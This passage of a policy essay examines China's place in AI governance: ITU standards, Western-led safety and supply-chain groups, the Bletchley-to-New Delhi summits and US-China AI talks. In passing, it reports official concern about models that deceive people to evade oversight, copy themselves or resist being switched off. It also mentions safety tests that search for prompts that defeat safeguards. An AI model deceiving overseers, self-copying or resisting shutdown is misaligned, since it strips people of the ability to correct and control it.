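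China's partners on this question included India and Viet Nam, which both have territorial disputes with it. India drafted with Beijing even though it belongs to the Quad, one of the groups that Lu Chuanying and colleagues listed as evidence against Washington. Chinese officials in Doha argued mainly for equal participation. MIIT reported that, at the delegation's reception, Vice Minister Xiong Jijun supported a central role for the UN, and Cao Xiaolin, China's ambassador to Qatar, said that every country should have equal *huayuquan*, or discourse power, in shaping the digital future.

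The conference closed on 27 November. On AI, governments agreed to promote its "secure and interoperable use", support international standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists these among the main priorities. *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) describes the result as an expansion of the ITU's work on AI.

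The United States does not seem to have won the argument over the name, since the ITU's announcement still used "AI". It may have done better on substance, because the published priorities omit governance, regulation and ethics, as it wanted, but the old resolution contained little on them either. The exact compromise was not public at the end of November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that 158 of the 179 countries attending had signed the Final Acts, and that the ITU had restricted the provisional text to authorised users.

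Like the administration's speeches, the American proposal counts against the claim that the West uses talk of safety to write the rules. The United States tried to keep the ITU out of AI governance and ethics, even though an American ran the agency. Someone who thinks the West's AI rules are meant to contain China could answer that Washington preferred forums where China had no vote. That explanation fits the Biden years better than the autumn of 2026, when Trump was rejecting all international control of AI.

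### How much influence China has

Warnings about Chinese influence often rely on the number of Chinese proposals. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that China had submitted 830 technical documents on wired communications to the ITU in one year, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. Chinese companies were by far the most active in the surveillance work that the *Financial Times* described.

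A count of proposals measures effort better than success. The failed New IP proposal would have added to China's total. Some Chinese local governments have also paid companies that lead international standards, which rewards quantity. American companies do much of their standards work outside the ITU, including in the IETF and industry consortia, so ITU figures understate their activity.

In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, a 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise concluded that American politicians had exaggerated the threat. They drew on comments that American companies and standards organisations had sent to NIST. Many of the comments expressed confidence in the international system. The companies had an interest in keeping the government out of their work, but they would also have suffered if China had been rigging the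 standards for their products.

Posts give a mixed picture:

| Position | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top five elected posts at the ITU after Doha | None | Secretary-general |
| ITU Council | Seat | Seat |
| Radio Regulations Board | Seat, and the chair in 2027 | Seat |
| 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference | Host | Offered to host, but lost |
| ISO/IEC AI committee (SC 42) | Hosted the first meeting | Secretariat |

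China's own announcements also suggest that it has achieved less than its critics fear. The Doha conference adopted a resolution on radio frequencies for lunar exploration, which China had proposed with Russia and Brazil. MIIT's *中俄巴联合推动国际电信联盟月球探索新决议在2026年全权代表大会顺利通过* (2026) called this an important breakthrough in rule-making and said it was the first new resolution on radio communications that China had led at a Plenipotentiary. The ministry had every reason to make the achievement sound large, but its claim also means that China had never led such a resolution before, despite having sat on the Council since 1972.

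Other countries also use these bodies for their own purposes. At the ITU's 2025 development conference, Egypt led a resolution on technical help with AI for poorer countries, and delegates negotiated over it for more than ten days, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Most of the governments in such a vote mainly want training and cheaper connections, so it is poorly described as a contest between two powers.

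### The small place of catastrophic risk

Very little of this work concerns AI that could cause mass harm. ITU (2025) told a UN commission that it had more than 470 AI standards published or in development. Its examples covered network management, AI's energy use, radio spectrum monitoring, smart cities and checking whether a video is authentic. None of them deals with a model that helps someone design a pathogen, though a faulty standard in one of these fields could still do real damage, especially to a telephone network in an emergency.

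SC 42 comes closer. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how organisations should set up a system for managing AI risks, much as an older ISO standard does for product quality. An auditor can check that a company has assessed its risks without deciding whether its model is safe. In 2024 the committee also published a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, which covers how an operator can observe a system's state and take back control. This is relevant to loss of control in the ordinary engineering sense, but the specification was not written for a system that resists being switched off.

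Most Western technical work on catastrophic misuse has taken place outside these committees. NIST's AI safety institute, for example, drafted guidelines in 2024 on preventing the misuse of powerful models for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Standards bodies may be too slow for the subject, because a standard that takes three years to write would have to describe tests for models that did not exist when the work began.

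Human-rights groups objected to the camera standards, engineers objected to New IP, and companies on all sides wanted specifications that suited their products. These disputes were not about catastrophe either, and the participants rarely mentioned extinction.

Chinese delegates are among those who have used the word "safety" at the ITU. APT's *New Res (AI)*, an undated Asia-Pacific proposal, called for ITU standards work to ensure "Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. Its lead contact had a China Telecom address, and the assisting contacts came from India, Malaysia and Iran. The ITU's assembly adopted a resolution on AI standards in New Delhi in 2024, ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), but its title refers only to AI "in support of" telecommunications. If a Western company had led the proposal, a reader who thinks in terms of discourse power would probably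 have asked what the company stood to gain from defining safety.

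## Who may join the democracies' AI governance groups

China belongs to the ITU and ISO, which are open to almost any country, so Western officials never had to decide whether to admit it. Western governments have also set up smaller groups whose founders chose the members. China belongs to none of the six that matter for AI.

| Group and starting date | Test for joining | Members | Task | China's position | In 2026 |
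|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, June 2020 | Support for the OECD's AI principles, and the existing members' approval | 15 at first, 44 by July 2024 | Research and advice on responsible AI | Not invited | Part of the OECD |
| US-EU Trade and Technology Council, June 2021 | None, as it has only two parties | United States and EU | Coordinating trade and technology policy | Not eligible | Apparently dormant since 2024 |
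| G7 Hiroshima process, May 2023 | G7 membership, with a "Friends Group" for others | Seven countries and the EU | Voluntary code for makers of advanced AI | Not eligible for the G7, and not a "friend" | Continuing |
| Council of Europe AI convention, May 2024 | A part in the negotiations, or a later invitation | 57 countries and the EU negotiated it | Binding treaty on AI and human rights | Not a negotiator | Open for signature |
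| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | A government-backed institute or office for AI safety | Nine countries and the EU | Shared methods for testing advanced models | Absent | Same members, new name |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Signing a declaration on trusted supply chains | Seven at first, 25 by October 2026 | Securing minerals, chips and other supplies for AI | The unnamed rival | Growing |

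### Shared values as an entry test

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership in 2018 as a panel that would study AI much as the UN's climate panel studies global warming. The first Trump administration feared heavy regulation and stayed out until May 2020, when it joined after negotiations over the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties. He also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape facial recognition standards at the UN.

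Kratsios gave countering China as a reason for joining the group at all, which is good evidence that Washington, at least, wants to keep China out. But his stated concern was surveillance, not catastrophe, and five years later he told the Security Council that fears of catastrophe were an ideological fixation.

The formal entry requirement was less strict than his language. Members had to support the AI principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019. China accepted much of the same text a month later, when it endorsed the G20's AI principles, which came largely from the OECD's. The members were also fairly lenient about democracy. Singapore was a founder, although Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes it as partly free. Türkiye, which Freedom House classes as not free, joined later.

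China's absence from the Trade and Technology Council reveals much less, since Japan could not join that either. The G7, too, was a club of rich democracies decades before it took up AI. Its Hiroshima process does deal with catastrophic risk. In October 2023, after five months of work, the G7 governments published a code of conduct that asked companies to check whether their most advanced models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, or could copy themselves. Japan started the process's Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, including the United Arab Emirates, which is ruled by hereditary monarchs. In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (June 2026) expected the G7's work on AI governance to continue, although they thought the rush to regulate had eased.

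The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member states. Its members negotiated the AI convention with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. Azerbaijan took part as a member, although Freedom House rates it not free. Governments kept out campaign groups as well as China. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that Washington had got the groups excluded from the drafting sessions. The treaty exempts national security, so it would do little to restrain a military AI race even if China signed. China could still join once the treaty is in force, but only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

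### The network of safety institutes

A treaty on human rights can reasonably begin with countries that claim to respect them, but leaving China out of the network of AI safety institutes is harder to justify. The network's members study how advanced models could cause mass harm, and China faces that danger too. China was absent from the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, to which Schumer sent his message about the Chinese Communist Party.

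Raimondo, whose department organised the meeting jointly with the State Department, had sounded more open than Schumer. That September, she told the Associated Press she was still working out which other scientists might come. She also said that every country should be able to cooperate against the use of AI for bioterrorism. There are three plausible explanations for China's absence, and all three could be true.

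One is values, which Raimondo had stressed in her Seoul statement that May. The membership roughly fits, since Freedom House rates seven of the nine countries free and the other two, Kenya and Singapore, partly free. But a government's respect for human rights does not affect whether its scientists can measure a model's knowledge of pathogens. A country's absence from the network also does not always mean that the members disapprove of its politics. India, a democracy, announced its own safety institute in January 2025 and was still not in the network in July 2026.

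Fear of leaks is a better explanation for the limits on membership. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers have to ask it the questions a competent weapon-maker would ask, then look for prompts that defeat its safeguards. A full record of such a test would be useful to anyone trying to build that weapon. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber details. The American institute, which was chairing the network, had a further reason for caution. Time reported that just before the San Francisco meeting, the institute announced a task force with the defence and energy departments, among others, to study AI's effect on nuclear security and conventional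 military capabilities.

Officials who fear that leaked test details could help a terrorist must believe the models are dangerous, so that fear, if real, is evidence against the claim that Western alarm is insincere. But officials who only wanted to protect a military lead would also keep those details secret.

Neither motive explains why China was missing from the less sensitive work. One of the three priorities in San Francisco was synthetic content, such as faked images used for fraud. The guidance the network finished in 2026 is public and covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and recording what happened in a test. The members could have invited Chinese scientists to discuss these subjects and kept the biology and hacking tests to themselves.

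The remaining explanation is that nobody knew whom to invite. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that several Chinese groups were competing in 2024 to become the national institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Yi Zeng, the researcher who had warned the Security Council about extinction, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and presented a similar body under another name at the UN in September. The government had not publicly endorsed any of them. If the Americans had invited one, they would have been taking sides before Beijing had chosen.

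However, the organisers were flexible about this with friendly countries. France was a founding member of the network in November 2024 but did not announce its institute until the following January. An existing government office was evidently enough to join, and China had several, including research bodies under its industry ministry that were already testing models. The confusion in China probably made it easier to leave the country out, but I doubt it was decisive.

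### A Chinese counterpart

The uncertainty ended in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and research groups under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads Tsinghua's CISS, described it as China's equivalent of the other countries' institutes and said it had government support.

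CnAISDA was an odd match for the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, although several of its members did. It seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps because the two audiences have different priorities.

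These details would support a Western version of the containment reading, in which China uses safety talk to get into meetings. Singer and colleagues think the government probably did give its backing mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. But they also think the experts involved, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, are genuinely worried about catastrophe. In a document for the Paris event, CnAISDA called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence.

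China's new body did not change the network's membership. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, AISI listed the same ten members as in 2024. Dropping "safety" from the name had not changed the membership, which suggests that China's absence never depended on safety language.

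By then there were new obstacles. Washington had put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist, and members of Congress had proposed limits on joint AI research with China. American policymakers also worried that technical cooperation might improve Chinese systems with military uses. One CnAISDA member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also provides testing services to the military industry, which would not have reassured them. It is unclear how much China wants to join, because CnAISDA's plan makes the UN the central forum and gives the institutes a supporting role.

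### Pax Silica drops the democratic test

The second Trump administration made much less effort to present its main AI group, Pax Silica, as a community of democracies. The group is a non-binding partnership to secure the supplies that AI depends on. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists seven founding countries: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. The founding declaration, reproduced in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, does not mention democracy, human rights or AI safety. Its signatories promise to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern" and to work with partners committed to fair market practices.

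By June 2026 Pax Silica's members included Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Freedom House rates all three not free. Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need, and the Emirates already had an AI partnership with Washington. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that American officials insist on democratic values to keep China out but waive them for countries with minerals they want. This inconsistency is harder to dismiss as a change of personnel because Kratsios advised Trump on technology in both administrations.

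In a draft letter of August 2026, State Department officials warned partners to stay away from China's rival organisation, writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". At the launch of Pax Silica, LatestLY reported, the department had denied that the initiative was about "isolating others", which is hard to reconcile with the letter. Stanciuc traces the letter to Kazakhstan's decision to join both groups. The country's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and three weeks later Kazakhstan was one of 29 founding signatories of the Chinese-led body. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers. Its two national supercomputers run on American chips, so it has a lot to lose if Washington makes it choose.

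Reuters, which obtained the letter, could not establish whether or when Washington would send it. In November ten governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that they referred to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers without naming China. Kazakhstan's absence from the ten proves little, because the EU, which had joined Pax Silica in June, was also absent. The American commitment is also less costly than it sounds. The State Department said in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

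Of these six groups, Pax Silica most clearly supports the claim that the United States wants to keep China out. It also gives some support to the claim about slowing China, because members are supposed to coordinate export controls. But its founders did not justify it by warning of catastrophe. When 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity in June, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He described the dangers as threats to cyber security and infrastructure.

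### Whether a club can govern a global hazard

Chinese critics object to these groups in similar language, whatever the groups' purpose. In Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. This complaint is rather weak against a supply-chain agreement, since countries, including China, often choose their suppliers. It is much stronger against the safety network, because a catastrophe would spread beyond the members' borders. CnAISDA's Paris document accordingly called for an "inclusive" system that would let the whole world track the most advanced models and curb the spread of dangerous ones.

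Defenders of small groups reply that such groups agree faster and can admit others later. The G7 wrote its code in five months, and the safety network took about 20 months to finish its first guidance document, compared with roughly three years for an ISO standard. The Global Partnership nearly tripled in size, mostly by merging its work with the OECD's, but the safety network has not admitted anyone since it began. Scott and Pan want the network to admit more countries working on AI measurement, but they also want allies to unite against Chinese influence, so they probably do not mean China.

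Countries that join later also have less say. The Hiroshima Friends Group endorsed a code that the G7 had already written. An invitation to do the same would not satisfy a Chinese official who cares about the power to set rules.

Nuclear history partly supports both sides. Seven countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s to restrict exports that could help others build nuclear weapons. China joined only in 2004, so a small group can grow, if slowly. But the Soviet Union was one of the original seven. Its Cold War rivals wanted a small group and still included the country whose cooperation they most needed.

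If China joined the safety network, it would grow from ten members to 11. One distrustful member could slow the work more than several friendly ones, especially if the others had to vet everything they shared. Some members already accept part of that risk in their own dealings with China. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

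## China's invitations to the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The hosts of all four global AI summits invited China. This is the best evidence against a simple containment reading, because a host that wanted to keep China out of AI governance could have chosen not to invite it. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, China signed a declaration on AI risks along with all ten members of the safety network, which leaves China out and first met a year later. But China did not join every session or back every text at the summits.

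| Summit and host | China's delegation | Text | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Nov 2023 (Britain) | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, second day | Wu, according to Beijing | Statement on safety testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (South Korea and Britain) | Absent from the leaders' session | Seoul Declaration | No | Yes | Yes |
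| Seoul, second day | Present at the ministers' session | Ministerial Statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, Feb 2025 (France, with India) | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi, Feb 2026 (India) | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Sunak's decision

Britain did not initially plan to include China in the Bletchley summit. It first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", according to the Financial Times. By September 2023 ministers had changed their minds. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the newspaper that he did not think there could be "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China", although he was still working out what part China would play.

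A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded. He listed dangers ranging from chemical and biological weapons to a complete loss of human control, though he thought the last very unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it.

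Sunak also said that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment, so Lu Chuanying and colleagues were right that he wanted leadership as well as safety. But he could have pursued leadership at the summit of allies that his government had first proposed.

Rishi Sunak's invitation to China annoyed members of his own party. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reported that his predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to reconsider it. Her letter, quoted in the South China Morning Post, said that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Japan, the United States and the European Union also resisted, according to Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, an automated news summary that does not explain their objections.

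GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* had warned that inviting China might dampen other governments' enthusiasm, increase disagreement among participants, and make some subjects harder to discuss. The invitation did Sunak little harm. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that he had weathered the controversy, and Elon Musk called China's involvement "essential".

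Sunak could not have known that when he sent the invitation. He invited China despite the drawbacks he expected, which is good evidence that his government wanted China involved, even though he also benefited because a "global" summit would have looked odd without China. The invitation is much weaker evidence of what Washington wanted, since it went along with a guest list it had not chosen.

### Two days at Bletchley

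Chinese commentators expected Britain to shut China out of part of the summit. *The Guardian* reported that September that Sunak might bar Chinese officials from half of the summit over fears of spying. Qin An, a Chinese security specialist, told Global Times that the "like-minded" countries were forming a "small circle" of American allies. China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) made a similar complaint.

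Wu Zhaohui shared the stage with Gina Raimondo when he spoke in the opening session. He said that Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). He also wanted developing countries to have more say. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, noted that Wu defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and adapt them, and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an American analyst, took the remark about nations' rights as an allusion to US chip controls, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

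Wu was not seen in public on the second day. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the senior meeting that Sunak chaired, and Quartz reported that China had not attended. China's science ministry said the next day that Wu had been there. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) suggested that Britain might have kept quiet about him because he was junior to the other participants, because it may have wanted to present a united front, or because China did not back that day's agreement. Dowden had already said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions.

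The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the agreement, which covered tests of new models before and after release. Ten countries and the EU joined it. They planned to share results where they safely could and to "develop in due course shared standards". OpenAI, Google, Mistral and other Western companies took part. No Chinese company did, although Alibaba and Tencent had attended the summit.

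This part of the summit fits the containment reading best. China joined in declaring AI dangerous, and then a smaller group without China began work on the tests. Eight of the ten countries in that group later founded the safety network with Kenya and the EU. Confusion over which Chinese institute to invite may help to explain China's absence from the network in 2024, but it cannot explain its absence from the 2023 group, because the participants then were governments.

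The agreement was not aimed at Chinese companies, however. The governments took responsibility for outside testing of models "developed within their countries", so the burden would fall mainly on American and European companies. It is also unclear whether Britain refused China a place. The Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why it had not agreed to the proposal, and if Beijing turned down an offer, its absence is not evidence of British motives.

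### What the Bletchley signatories said about catastrophe

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), China, the United States and the other signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about risks in cyber security and biotechnology. They also warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and said these dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

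That is strong language for diplomats, but it committed their governments to very little. The governments promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, and they twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could keep its censorship rules and Britain its policy of not rushing to regulate. Signing required little of China, which supports Sheehan's doubts about what its signature meant. Global Times reported the agreement in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*, but still called the Western approach to China hypocritical.

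### Seoul and the scientific report

South Korea and Britain split the second summit into two meetings. On 21 May 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley met by video and adopted the Seoul Declaration. China attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign the statement that 27 other countries and the EU endorsed.

The ministers described catastrophic risks more specifically than the Bletchley signatories had, citing models that might help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. China did not sign the ministers' statement, so its Bletchley signature does not by itself prove that it was alarmed. Beijing may not have wanted to endorse work that a smaller group had begun without it. Raimondo had also used the summit's opening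 to say which societies should write the rules.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 developers to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, though two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, notes that several signatories have not yet published the safety frameworks they promised. Although Zhipu had signed, the American government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military.

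China's invitation to Bletchley had a more lasting effect on scientific advice. Sunak had proposed that a panel of experts, nominated by the countries attending, report on the state of AI science. Every country at the summit welcomed the planned report, according to the chair's statement published by the UK government. This became the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Yi Zeng was China's nominee to the panel for the interim edition of May 2024, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, served as senior advisers.

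The panel could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what went in, so neither Chinese nor American experts had a veto. A government that wanted to control what the world believed about AI risk would have had little reason to give China a seat on the panel. In February 2026, *Time* reported that the United States had declined to back the report's second edition, which China supported.

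### The reversal in Paris

China sent a much more senior official to the third summit. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, attended as Xi Jinping's special representative "at the invitation of the host", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). He said China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share the benefits of AI, Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported.

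The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks. According to Knight's *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (2025), it kept some of the government's main AI policy staff away, including the official who had represented the United States at earlier summits. Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Shivaram, 2025). He had come to talk about opportunity. He wanted American AI to remain "the gold standard worldwide", according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

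Vance discussed security mainly as a matter of hostile states. In the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and promised to block them. He also advised governments to be suspicious when large companies asked for safety rules, and to consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Chinese theorists of discourse power ask much the same question about safety talk, but they suspect Washington rather than established technology companies.

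Vance's speech supports the claims that Washington wants to set the standard and hold China back, though he pursued both aims without relying on talk of AI safety.

China then signed the summit's final statement, as did 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not. The text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not mention catastrophic harm. In the passage on trust and safety, the governments praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". Britain complained that the statement did too little about national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Neither China's signature nor Britain's refusal is therefore good evidence of how seriously each government took the dangers of AI.

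Knight, who had recently left the American safety institute, provides stronger evidence for the containment reading. Two months after the summit, Knight urged the administration to keep leading the network of safety institutes and to work with other international bodies, partly to stop "ideologically biased models" from becoming the global standard. Knight was thus recommending safety cooperation as a way to limit Chinese influence. But Knight was warning about censorship, data collection and hidden code in Chinese models, and was writing for an administration more easily moved by competition with China than by fear of AI.

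### Agreement in New Delhi

Indian officials decided to invite China to the New Delhi summit, so the invitation is weak evidence about the West. Analysts quoted in Global Times (2025) saw it as an Indian effort to engage a major AI power. China's delegation, led by Vice Minister Chen Jiachang, was smaller than the one it sent to Paris. IAPS suggests the delegation may have been smaller partly because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year.

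China, the United States and Britain agreed on a summit text again when all three endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint reported 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration required so little that the United States could sign it even as Michael Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit. IAPS found that the language was largely aspirational, that much of it came from earlier UN resolutions, and that it did not mention frontier AI or its risks.

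### Whether China changed the texts

China could attend the Bletchley summit and still have little influence on the rules, because Britain chose the subject, decided who would attend each meeting and built the declaration around "frontier AI", a term from Western laboratories and policy circles. A Chinese official who thinks in terms of discourse power could fairly say that China had been invited to endorse somebody else's definition of the problem.

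No public record shows which amendments China proposed to the Bletchley Declaration, but its wording can be compared with texts written without China. The Bletchley signatories mentioned human rights but not democracy. Six months later, the smaller group in Seoul called for AI cooperation to protect "democratic values". The testing statement at Bletchley, which China did not back, referred repeatedly to national security and to governments with "aligned interests". Neither phrase appears in the declaration. China's presence may have kept such language out, but so may the presence of Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which also signed.

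The declaration met only some of Wu's requests. It included help for developing countries, which Brazil, Kenya and several other signatories also had reason to want. It did not endorse the open release of models or a right for every nation to develop AI. The clauses about national circumstances suited China and Sunak's light approach to regulation equally well.

By the Paris summit, the agenda had moved closer to Wu's. The signatories supported open AI models, more help for developing countries and a UN dialogue on AI governance. China probably welcomed all three, but France had its own reason to promote open models, because its leading AI company, Mistral, releases many of them. China also accepted a text that acknowledged the work of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, none of which it belongs to.

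The evidence of Chinese access to the drafting is clearer for New Delhi. Liang Zheng, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, sat in one of the summit's working groups and made detailed recommendations on its final documents, according to the institute's own account, I-AIIG (2026). Other governments could also study the text beforehand. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft sent to European delegations eight days before the summit's main sessions. The institute does not identify any sentence that Liang changed, so China's influence on the wording remains unproven.

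Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. It wants to emphasise participation by all countries, including developing ones. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations, and the government expects to spend nearly six million francs on them, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It would be unsurprising for a neutral host to invite China. Whether China takes part in any smaller meeting on testing or standards would be more informative, because it was absent from that kind of meeting at Bletchley.

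## Direct talks on AI risk between Washington and Beijing

At the AI summits, China was one of dozens of participants, and the host chose the subject. In direct talks with the United States, it is one of two parties and can refuse any text. Joe Biden agreed to such talks in 2023 and Donald Trump revived them in 2026, though an American government that wanted only to write the rules would gain little from them.

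### One day in Geneva

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials from both sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and focused on military uses of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

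The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once seen talks on climate change. China's science and industry ministries played only a supporting role. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

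Neither side got much from the talks. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round under Biden. Chinese officials were discussing shared dangers with Chhabra, who had also worked on the controls restricting their supply of chips. That would have made it easier for them to believe that American concern about AI safety was meant to contain China.

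### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, so Washington was asking China to accept a limit it had already accepted itself.

The subject was also plainly catastrophic, and no market share was at stake. But both leaders gave up very little by making the statement, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine to make the launch decision. The statement included no means of verification. It also left open how far AI could shape the warnings and advice on which a president would act, and a false warning could be as dangerous as an automated launch.

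### The revival under Trump

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to the government website gov.cn. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks solely on AI since Trump's return to office.

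Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of trade consultations that the two teams held the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Dario Amodei had recently published his essay on slowing AI and staying ahead of China, so the subject was already in the news.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump supported continued dialogue and said AI concerned humanity's future. But he said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

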